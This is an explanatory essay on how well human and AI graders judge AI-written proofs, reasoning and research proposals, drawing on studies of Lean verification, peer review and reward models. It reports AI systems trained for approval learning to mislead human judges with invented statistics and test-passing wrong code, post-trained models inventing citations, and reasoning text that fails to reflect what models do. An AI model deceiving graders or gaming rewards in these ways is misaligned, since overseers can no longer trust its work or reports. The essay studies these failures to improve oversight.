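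AI systems have improved quickly at such problems. In the third batch, which First Proof published in October 2026, the best of five systems got nine of ten problems right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Scores ran from −1 to 1, and one system scored zero on five problems because it chose not to answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the scoring takes into account the work of reading a wrong proof. It also warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

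Expert reading is slow, so researchers have also tested AI judges on whole proofs. Fang and colleagues had a model review each solution eight times and rejected the solution if any review found an error. Experts judged 8.7% of the accepted solutions wrong and 18.1% of the rejected ones correct. Among rejected solutions in which only one of the eight reviews found an error, 68% were correct.

A judge can be accurate on average but unreliable on a single proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between automatic and human grades after averaging the grades over all of each system's proofs, but recommends that people check individual results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that AI judges gave credit to two proofs from NVIDIA's Nemotron system at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the official graders gave each proof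 one point out of seven.

AI judges also reject correct proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported and confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct. The judge had compared them with a longer published proof and marked them wrong for leaving out a case that the problem did not require.

### When a computer checks every step

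Proof-checking software can check whether a proof is correct without a human reader. The best-known example is Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write both a theorem and its proof. A small program at its core accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long or strange the proof is.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading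 it at ten seconds a line, 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years. A 76,000-line version followed within a week and also passed the computer checks that Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No human grader could have supplied that verdict. Lean can also check thousands of failed attempts during training and report the line where each one fails, so developers can use it to reward correct proofs without paying anyone to read them. This feedback is rapid and unequivocal. But a failed check shows only that this version of the proof doesn't work. The idea behind it may still be good, and the proof may need only a small repair.

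People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, because Lean's definitions can differ from ordinary usage. For example, if a and b are declared as natural numbers, which have no negatives, then a − b is 0 whenever b is larger, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook without noticing this may prove a different statement from the one in the book. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the 17 million lines.

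A checked proof doesn't guarantee that the English explanation alongside it is correct. An AI system may write a flawed argument in English and then, when translating it into Lean, fill the gap with a different argument that works. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reports that AI agents working alone also translate proofs differently from the way people prefer. A proof that passes every check may still be written in a way that mathematicians can't use.

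Lean doesn't check whether a proof credits its sources. Several First Proof solutions to a problem about Möbius bands followed a published paper closely, and one copied parts of it line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. The mathematics was good enough to pass, but the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected the solution at once.

Lean also can't show which problems are worth solving. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing AI systems on it. A mathematician who judges that a conjecture is important learns whether she was right from what other people manage to do with it, which may take decades.

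## Whether AI reasoning text gives graders cues that stay valid

A grader may read an AI system's reasoning text to find out whether a step is correct. She can check a statement that 25% of 16 is 4 without knowing how the system arrived at it, just as the First Proof referees could assess a proof without knowing which system had written it. She may also want to know what the system is doing or what it will do next, and for this the text has to reflect the computation that produces the answer. If it doesn't, she could judge every sentence correctly and still be wrong about what the system is doing or will do.

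Grading steps in mathematics mostly requires only judging whether they are correct. But part of the appeal of process supervision, as Stuhlmüller and Byun put it, is that people understand what each step is for. A developer who approves the written steps hopes he has also approved the process that produced them.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. It used reasoning texts that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for 15 primary-school maths problems. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and people had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target.

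The researchers established the right answers by experiment. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so only the deletion could alter the result. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out anything in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and found no mistakes. Each question offered one sentence whose deletion had changed the target and three whose deletion hadn't. It also showed how the changed sentence began, as a hint.

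People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither education nor experience with AI made a significant difference. People who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

Majority votes did somewhat better. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, and that option was right on 10 of them, or 40% (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. As with Goldberg's psychologists, agreement was a poor sign of accuracy.

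In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead started to plan what it should find first. Deleting the more obvious candidate, an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the number from the problem itself.

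This example also shows that a sentence can matter and still fail the test if the same information appears elsewhere. Deleting a sentence can also change the order of a model's steps without changing its answer. Many participants were probably looking for the sentence from which the target logically follows, which is a sensible way to read an argument. Their low scores suggest that the logic of a text is a poor guide to what made the model write its next sentence, but they don't show that the participants misunderstood the mathematics.

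Remarks about how to approach a problem may matter even to people who only grade steps. Lightman and colleagues' graders would have rated a remark about breaking the problem down as neutral at best, although the model's next sentence depended on it. If a company trained a system to leave out such remarks, the system's reasoning might get worse, and the company's graders would have had no way to predict this.

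### Predicting what the system will do

If a reader could tell from the whole text what the system was about to do, she might not need to know which sentences influenced which others. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this with requests that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for ways to smuggle drugs across a border. They used open models that other developers had trained to reason about maths and science but had not given further safety training. These models sometimes wrote that a request was illegal and then gave the instructions anyway.

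Seven computer science graduate students read the reasoning behind 60 responses and predicted whether each response would be safe. Some of them first received 100 examples with the right answers marked.

| | Students shown 100 examples | Students shown none |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| Agreement between students (kappa) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The F1 score combines the share of responses a student called safe that were safe with the share of all safe responses that the student found. It is more informative than accuracy here because up to 75% of the responses in the researchers' data were unsafe. Someone who predicted "unsafe" every time could have been nearly as accurate as the students, but would have had an F1 score of 0.

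The study is too small to show that the examples did harm. Each group had three or four students, and their scores varied enough that a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The gap in accuracy amounts to about one response in 60. The study was also a weak test of whether people can learn the task, because the students didn't practise with feedback. They had finished examples, which one student thought would take at least 12 hours to study fully. Another found the examples intuitive enough not to look at them again.

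In interviews afterwards, some students told Chan and colleagues that they had relied on how long the reasoning was, or on words such as "illegal", but noticed that these features weren't consistently connected with the result. One student spent over an hour on the examples without finding a strategy. If the examples contain no pattern that people can easily see, each person may find a different false one, which would explain why the students who studied the examples agreed less with one another.

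The model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it writes, predicted the responses better than its reasoning text did, but the students could not see this activity. Given the same 100 examples, a simple classifier trained on the activity outscored both groups of students, as well as GPT-4.1, which had read the reasoning and the examples. On a larger set of requests, the classifier's F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.52 for a small version of GPT-4.1 that read the text and 0.44 for a classifier trained on the text.

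AI readers also did badly, so the students' inexperience is probably not the whole explanation. In lens-model terms, the cues in the text seem to have had a low *R*ₑ, so even a reader who weighed them perfectly would often have been wrong. The classifier could also make useful predictions well before the reasoning ended. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's response may largely have been fixed early, and that much of the later text only elaborated on it. If so, a grader reassured by a careful discussion of the risks near the end would have been paying attention to the wrong part.

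These results cover only refusals by fairly small models. Models with more safety training may write reasoning that matches their answers better. But a grader couldn't tell this from the text alone, since reasoning can read equally well whether or not it matches the answer.

### How training wears out a cue

Kahneman and Klein's conditions include stationarity, meaning the relation between cues and outcomes stays the same over time. A grain inspector can count on this because wheat doesn't change in response to inspection. But developers keep adjusting the systems that produce AI text, often in response to graders' own scores.

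Suppose 70% of an AI system's answers are correct. A tidy derivation appears in 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so a grader learns to trust tidy derivations. Training on her grades then teaches the system to write tidy derivations whether or not its answers are correct, until 70% of the wrong answers have them.

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
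| Correct and tidy | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong and tidy | 6 | 21 |
| Chance that a tidy answer is correct | 56/62 = 90% | 56/77 = 73% |
| Chance that an untidy answer is correct | 14/38 = 37% | 14/23 = 61% |
| Correlation between tidiness and correctness | 0.57 | 0.11 |

If the grader approves every tidy answer, she now lets through 21 mistakes instead of 6. Tidiness is almost useless to her as a cue, because an answer picked at random is correct 70% of the time anyway. This can happen without the system trying to deceive her, because training strengthens whatever earns marks, and laying out a derivation neatly may be easier to learn than getting more derivations right.

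She is unlikely to notice the change by reading, since a tidy derivation looks the same as before. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 73%, she would need the outcomes of about 75 tidy answers from before the change and another 75 from after it. In mathematics she could have those within a day, but if she grades plans and learns of 20 outcomes a year, it would take more than seven years.

A cue can also lose its value when a company changes which answers it sends to graders. Lightman and colleagues made such a change deliberately when they collected PRM800K. In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the grades, 85% of the solutions reached the right answer, compared with only 13% in the main phase. In the main phase, the researchers ranked new solutions with their best reward model and sent graders the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong answer. They retrained the model on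 the latest grades between rounds, so any feature it had wrongly learned to score highly would tend to be common among the mistakes in the next round.

This could make a large difference to a grader who relied on how a solution looked. In the invented example, if tidy derivations still appeared in 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, a tidy solution would be correct 96% of the time in the opening phase and 38% of the time in the main one. If the selection picked only tidy mistakes, the 38% would fall to 11%. Tidiness would then be a slight sign of error, because 13% of all solutions in the main phase are correct.

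Lightman and colleagues' graders were well protected against this because they knew the final answer and could check the algebra line by line. Selecting answers in this way also made each grade more informative. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated that a similar method achieved the same improvement with about 2.6 times less data. Other companies therefore have a good reason to copy the method in fields where graders can check less, but there it could leave graders with misleading intuitions about ordinary answers.

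### Whether training for approval hides mistakes

In the best-known experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then judged each model's work from before and after training. Readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

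The models hardly became more accurate, but people accepted their mistakes much more often.

| Task | Source of the scores used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | A model of how people judge such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | A model of what chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Whether the program passed two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

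In the first of these cases, people ended up judging 58.5% of all the answers wrongly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues also found that the mistakes changed with training. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which readers easily noticed. After training, the arguments were consistent, and some supported a wrong answer with invented statistics. The researchers had chosen the two easy tests because programmers in a pilot study mostly wrote simple tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a programmer tried. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the programmers wrote, and they were also harder to read. Contradictions and early test failures had been valid signs of a mistake, but they were less common after training.

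However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each story to less than a tenth of the average story length. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

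Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two experiments on stories. They used a newer model that could read the whole story, gave the story to the reward model as well, and had the system reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the system learned little. They found similar but milder problems in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, and a tight length limit may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

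Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so they can't say how often people would accept the repaired system's mistakes. They still think it plausible that training for approval can teach systems to mislead people, but expect the original figures to be much too high for ordinary training.

That seems a fair conclusion where the judge can check the answer. But a reward model without the story, much like a person grading a thirty-year forecast, can't check which answer is right and can only reward what sounds right. The faulty set-up may therefore be a better guide to fields where graders can't check outcomes than to the tasks Wen and colleagues meant to study. Their own comparison fits this reading, since models trained on whether answers were correct became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

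More recent evidence concerns citations, which many readers take as a sign of careful work. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some versions had only learned to predict text, while others had also been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% without post-training and 56.7% with it. Asking for sources made the post-trained models invent many more citations, but had no such effect on the three original models without post-training.

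Naboulsi then built an automatic scorer trained only on surface features of citations, with no check on whether the sources existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers had more citations. A hurried grader who counts references would probably favor them too.

This doesn't prove that rewards for citing caused the invented references. Naboulsi didn't vary the rewards, and the post-trained models may have been following the instruction to give sources. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase inventions most where the temptation was greatest, and it didn't. Whatever the cause, a list of references from one of these post-trained models gave a grader much weaker evidence of research than the same list from a person would.

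The models that stand in for graders during training can make cues unreliable faster than the graders' own habits would. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs of answers that isolated a superficial feature, and found that their choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of the comparisons. A slight human preference for some feature could therefore become stronger in the model that does most of the scoring, and the system being trained would learn from that stronger preference.

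### Cues that hold for one model and not for the next

A cue can also become more reliable from one version of a model to the next. The clearest measurements are of a simple cue, whether a model gives a definite answer or admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of 3,000 factual questions, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model guesses on the questions that it can't answer correctly.

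Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in OpenAI's rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which it reviewed in September. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a drop of 38 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

If *a* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, the chance that a definite answer is right is:

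*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*)

If each model could answer half of the questions, a definite answer from GPT-5.6 Sol would be right 52% of the time, and one from GPT-6 Astra 66% of the time.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Chance that a definite answer is right, if the model can answer half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 53% |
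| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 50% | 67% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the models have different amounts of knowledge. The firm also appears to have revised the test since 2025, so the older rates may not be exactly comparable. Even so, the differences are large. Someone who had learned from Gemini 3 Pro how much to trust a definite answer would have been too suspicious of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

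Reasoning text can differ between models in the same way. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people identified the influential sentence 37.8% of the time in DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% of the time in Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. They presumably read both models' texts similarly, so the same habits helped them a little with DeepSeek-R1 and misled them with Qwen3.

A grader would have little time to learn each model's peculiarities from outcomes. Artificial Analysis reviewed GPT-6 Astra on September 9, 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. At 20 outcomes a year, a grader would see about three in two months, and those would mostly concern plans that older models had written. The full outcome of a five-year plan written by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 won't be known until 2031, when hardly anyone is likely to be using that model. Releases may also be getting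 more frequent. In November, Artificial Analysis said Google was continuing to accelerate its pace with Gemini 4 Neon, which followed Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks.

Some of what a grader knows will stay valid despite these changes, because it concerns the subject, not the author. For example, trials with many dropouts tend to mislead, whether a person or an AI system summarises them. What a grader has learned about authors transfers less well. Among people, fluent use of specialist terms is fair evidence of training, because it usually takes years to acquire. But language models write fluently about almost any subject, including those on which they make serious mistakes.

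Even a test of substance can lose its value if a system can pass it without doing the work, as the two easy programming tests showed. Counting citations is therefore a weak test. Checking that each source exists is better, but a system could pass by citing real papers that don't support its claims, as some of the First Proof solutions did. The grader has to read the papers to rule that out.

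## Research, where reviewers rarely learn whether they were right

A scientist who reviews a paper for a journal lists its faults and advises the editor whether to publish it. Once the editor has decided, one leading medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, sends the reviewer the other reviewers' comments and the editor's letter to the authors (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*). From these she learns what colleagues thought of the paper. If other scientists repeat the work, they may find out years later whether its main claim was true, but nobody is likely to tell her.

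The editor's decision is a weak test of a reviewer's judgment, partly because the reviewer's own advice influenced it. The decision also depends a good deal on who else reviews the paper. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. So a reviewer who liked a paper learns very little about its quality or her own judgment when it is rejected.

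A reviewer gets much better feedback on her own experiments than on her reviews, at least in fields where experiments are quick. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and AI systems plan experiments in AI research, using tasks in which scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes. Someone who expects a change to help can find out the same day that she was wrong.

A whole project takes longer. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers spent an average of 103 hours trying out each idea, all of which came from other people. Someone working full-time on such projects, 2,000 hours a year, could finish about 19. That would give her a reasonable number of outcomes to learn from, but only for ideas she had chosen to pursue. A person who grades research proposals written by an AI system is, like a reviewer, unlikely to learn whether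 she was right unless somebody carries out the proposals and tells her what happened.

### What happens when someone tries the ideas

Si and his colleagues had previously asked experts to score research ideas for new ways of prompting language models. People had written some of the ideas, and an AI system had written the others. For the later study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

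| Average score out of 10 | Before anyone tried the idea | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ones as proposals. Once the ideas had been carried out, the AI ones scored slightly lower, though that difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who had trained a system on the first scores would have rewarded whatever made the AI ideas look better than the human ones.

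The early scores also barely predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These estimates are rough because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 for AI ideas and 0.5 for human ideas. The later scores were also opinions, though from people who had seen the results, and noise in either set of scores would lower the correlation.

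Reviewers' comments suggest that the relationship is weak partly because, before the experiments, many reviewers scored what an idea would be worth if it worked. One said the outcome was "pretty hard to predict", then explained that the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded. This looks like the shortcut Kahneman and Klein describe, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked.

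Reviewers also gave credit for plans that nobody carried out. One AI idea included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead. Si and colleagues found six AI ideas in which an automatic evaluation had replaced a human one, but leaving those out didn't change the overall result. After seeing the experiments, reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

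### Experts against a model that had studied past results

Different reviewers can mean different things by a score of 6 for effectiveness. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a question with a definite answer. They gave descriptions of two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which one scored better on most of the benchmarks that researchers used to compare them. (This study is separate from Wen's earlier experiment on misleading answers.)

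The pairs came from published conference papers. An AI model extracted the methods and results, and both methods in a pair had to appear in the same paper to keep the comparison fair. Students checked the test pairs against the papers over four rounds, and the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, and every test pair included at least one method published after its knowledge cut-off, so the model could not have memorized the answer.

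For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language-processing research, five for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic. They judged 45 pairs that the researchers describe as challenging, and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority of the five specialists chose correctly on 22 pairs (48.9%). The trained model, which could also search for related papers, was right on 29 (64.4%). On the full test set, it was right on 77%.

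Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure for the specialists, 60.0%, which counts only the best performer on each topic. But they chose the best performers by their scores on the same 45 pairs, so luck alone would produce a high figure. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

The specialists' agreement is similarly unimpressive. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of a shared understanding of what works.

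These results suggest that the descriptions contained usable clues about which method would win, and that the specialists had not learned them. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment had some validity, but the specialists had not had an adequate opportunity to learn it. They had read many papers and run their own experiments, but they had not made thousands of predictions and found out immediately which were right. At nine minutes a pair, a person would need about 910 hours, or a little under half a working year, to work through all 6,000 training pairs. Nobody has tested how much a specialist would improve by doing this.

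The evidence for usable clues is stronger than the evidence about the specialists. If the specialists and the model were equally good, a gap as large as 22 to 29 would still appear roughly one time in seven. The specialists might also do better on ordinary pairs, or with more than nine minutes. The model's 77% rests on far more data, and Wen and colleagues gave it credit for a pair only if it chose the correct method in both orders.

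The model might have relied on superficial features that happen to correlate with success. Wen and colleagues tested 289 such features, including how mathematical or how specialised a method was. The model averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the feature favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser, so it relied on these features only partly. Mathematical complexity often misled the specialists, who preferred complex methods that turned out not to work.

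A test on unpublished work gave a weaker result. The model was right on 63.6% of 33 comparisons based on ideas that Si's volunteers had carried out. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the model can judge new ideas reliably.

### Why written reasoning did not teach the skill

Before training, GPT-4.1 got 51.4% of the pairs right, and the other leading models that Wen and colleagues tried did about as well. The researchers call this no better than guessing, which is a little harsh, because a model that guessed independently each time it saw a pair would get credit for only 25%. A model that answered consistently but couldn't tell which method was better would get 50%.

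By 2026, newer models did better without special training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a similar test, built from public leaderboards, in which a model predicts which of two methods scored higher on a particular benchmark. GPT-5 reached 61.1% under the same rule about order. It may have remembered some of the results, since many of the papers were already public when OpenAI trained it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, went from 25.3% to 77.1% after training on about 10,600 pairs with known results.

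Both teams also tried to teach models with written reasoning. The two columns below come from different sets of pairs, so only the changes within a column are informative.

| What the model learned from | GPT-4.1, in Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, in Mule and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| Results alone | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| AI-written reasoning that had reached the right answer | 48.0% | 25.5% |
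| Explanations taken from the papers | Not tested | 37.5% |
| Explanations from the papers, then rewards for correct predictions | Not tested | 71.4% |

Copying reasoning that had reached the right answer taught the models almost nothing. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1's reasoning was often unsound even when its conclusion was correct. That would not be surprising, since the model was right about half the time. Mule and colleagues used some reasoning from GPT-5, a better forecaster, and that did not help either.

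This does not fairly test whether good explanations can teach people or models to judge research. Mule and colleagues found usable explanations in the papers for only 170 training pairs, compared with thousands of results without explanations. The explanations also came from researchers who already knew which method had won.

The models that learned from rewards create another difficulty for people who grade reasoning. One version learned to write less and less, and sometimes justified its choice by saying that a method was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. It was still right on 71.4% of the pairs, ten points more than GPT-5. A careful grader would have been correct to mark down its reasoning, but would also have discouraged the better forecaster. Another version was equally accurate and gave coherent explanations, so accuracy did not require bad reasoning.

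The models' skill was also fairly specific. Mule and colleagues trained them only on language-processing benchmarks. On newer benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the version trained on results alone fell from 77.1% to 45.7%, and GPT-5 fell to 46.0%.

### What training and experience do for reviewers

Few journals can check their reviewers' judgments against later events, so most research on peer review measures something easier. Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, for example, rate every review from 1 to 5 based on how useful it was to the editor and the authors. A reviewer who correctly warned that an exciting result would not hold up could get a poor rating from an editor who disagreed with her.

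*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) used these ratings to look for the background that makes a good reviewer, drawing on 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers. Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Working at a university hospital weakly predicted them. So did sitting on an editorial board and having assessed grant applications, but each on only one of the two measures.

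Even with all the information combined, the statistical model was barely better than chance. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, it would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time. The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, which left less variation to predict, and a single editor's rating is a noisy measure. But these figures still give editors little reason to think they can choose good reviewers from their CVs.

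If reviewing taught people to review, older reviewers should write better reviews. Three of the four earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise found that younger reviewers wrote better ones. The fourth found that review quality was lowest among high-ranking reviewers known as leaders in their field. Younger reviewers may just have more time or more to prove.

Mayden (2012), in *Peer Review*, describes a similar result from a 14-year study by Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch, which followed the same reviewers. Editors' ratings of most reviewers fell slowly. The decline may reflect ageing or competing demands on reviewers' time, but editors may also have come to expect more, in which case the reviews need not have become worse. Either way, years of practice did not produce the steady improvement one would expect from people who were learning from their mistakes.

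Journals have tried to supply the missing lessons. Houry and colleagues summarise the earlier attempts.

| What reviewers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Brief written feedback, with the editor's rating of their review | No improvement in later reviews |
| Training workshops | Popular with those who attended, but no improvement in reviews |
| A self-taught course at another journal | Reviewers found slightly more errors in manuscripts, but the gain disappeared within six months |

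The course is the most informative of these for people who grade reasoning, because finding errors is a better measure of whether a reviewer is right than pleasing an editor is.

Houry and colleagues thought the earlier training had been too short and too general. Over four years, they randomly assigned the journal's new reviewers to work alone or with a mentor from the top 5% of its reviewers. The mentor also reviewed each of the newcomer's first three papers and discussed it with them by phone or email. The 24 mentored reviewers later averaged 3.5 out of 5, and the 22 others averaged 3.4.

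They concluded that mentoring did not help, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its margin of error runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6. Reviewers' average ratings at this journal have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a gain of 0.6 would be large. The mentoring was also light, averaging 2.6 contacts over the first three reviews.

All these programmes passed on the opinions of editors or senior colleagues, so even a successful one would mainly have taught reviewers what editors want. Houry and colleagues suspect that reviewers would need prompt, detailed feedback and quick chances to try again in order to improve, and they write that most journals offer neither. The little feedback reviewers get arrives long after they have finished thinking about the paper.

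### How much experts agree about research

Experts can agree and still be wrong, but low agreement limits how accurate they can be. The best recent figures come from Kim and colleagues, who asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists assessed the same criticisms independently.

| What the scientists had to decide | Same answer | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
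|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the criticism was correct | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant it was (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Whether it came with enough evidence | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kappa is low for correctness and evidence partly because most verdicts were favourable, as with Uesato and colleagues' graders. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer AC1, which also corrects for chance but is less affected by this imbalance. The low kappa is still informative for catching mistakes. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, the figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time.

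They disagreed most about significance. This is a problem when grading research, because a long list of correct but trivial objections can make a good argument look bad. Reviewers also notice different things. When two people reviewed the same paper, one raised only about 26% of the points that the other did. This may help a journal, since reviewers with different concerns raise more points between them. But an AI system trained on one reviewer's grades would learn a rather different idea of good research from one trained on another's.

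Experts seem to agree even less about ideas that nobody has tried. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, reanalysed expert ratings of 98 proposals from the earlier study by Si's team. When they repeatedly split each proposal's ratings into two random halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. Most proposals had only two ratings, so these correlations show roughly how well one expert's rating predicts another's.

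If experts' errors are independent, the correlation between one expert's ratings and the truth is about the square root of the correlation between two experts' ratings. That gives roughly 0.51 for novelty and 0.35 for feasibility. If experts share some errors, as people from the same field probably do, both figures are lower.

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 21 AI-written analyses of how to predict which lung-cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The experts' agreement on overall quality was −0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their ratings differed by only 0.67 points out of 7 on average, so the negative score does not mean that one expert liked what the other disliked. The analyses were similar enough in quality that small disagreements hid any difference between them. Two experts and 21 analyses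 are too few to tell us much about biomedical experts in general, but the result shows how easily a small panel can produce scores that are no use for choosing between good pieces of work.

### Where researchers do judge well

Reviewers seem more reliable when they criticise what a paper contains than when they predict what will happen. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the scientists considered 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer correct, and 79% of those by the worst. The scientists had picked the best and worst reviewers themselves, which probably widens the gap. Still, a second expert agreed with most of the criticisms. A reviewer can often tell from reading a paper whether it lacks a control group, much as a grader can check a line of algebra.

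Some reviewers also seem to be reliably better than others. Callaham (2007), replying to a reader in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, writes that good reviewers at his journal mostly stay good for many years, although a modest proportion deteriorate. So an editor can find good reviewers by rating their work, even though their CVs would not have identified them. Again, though, the ratings come from editors, and a reviewer could keep them high by sharing the editors' tastes.

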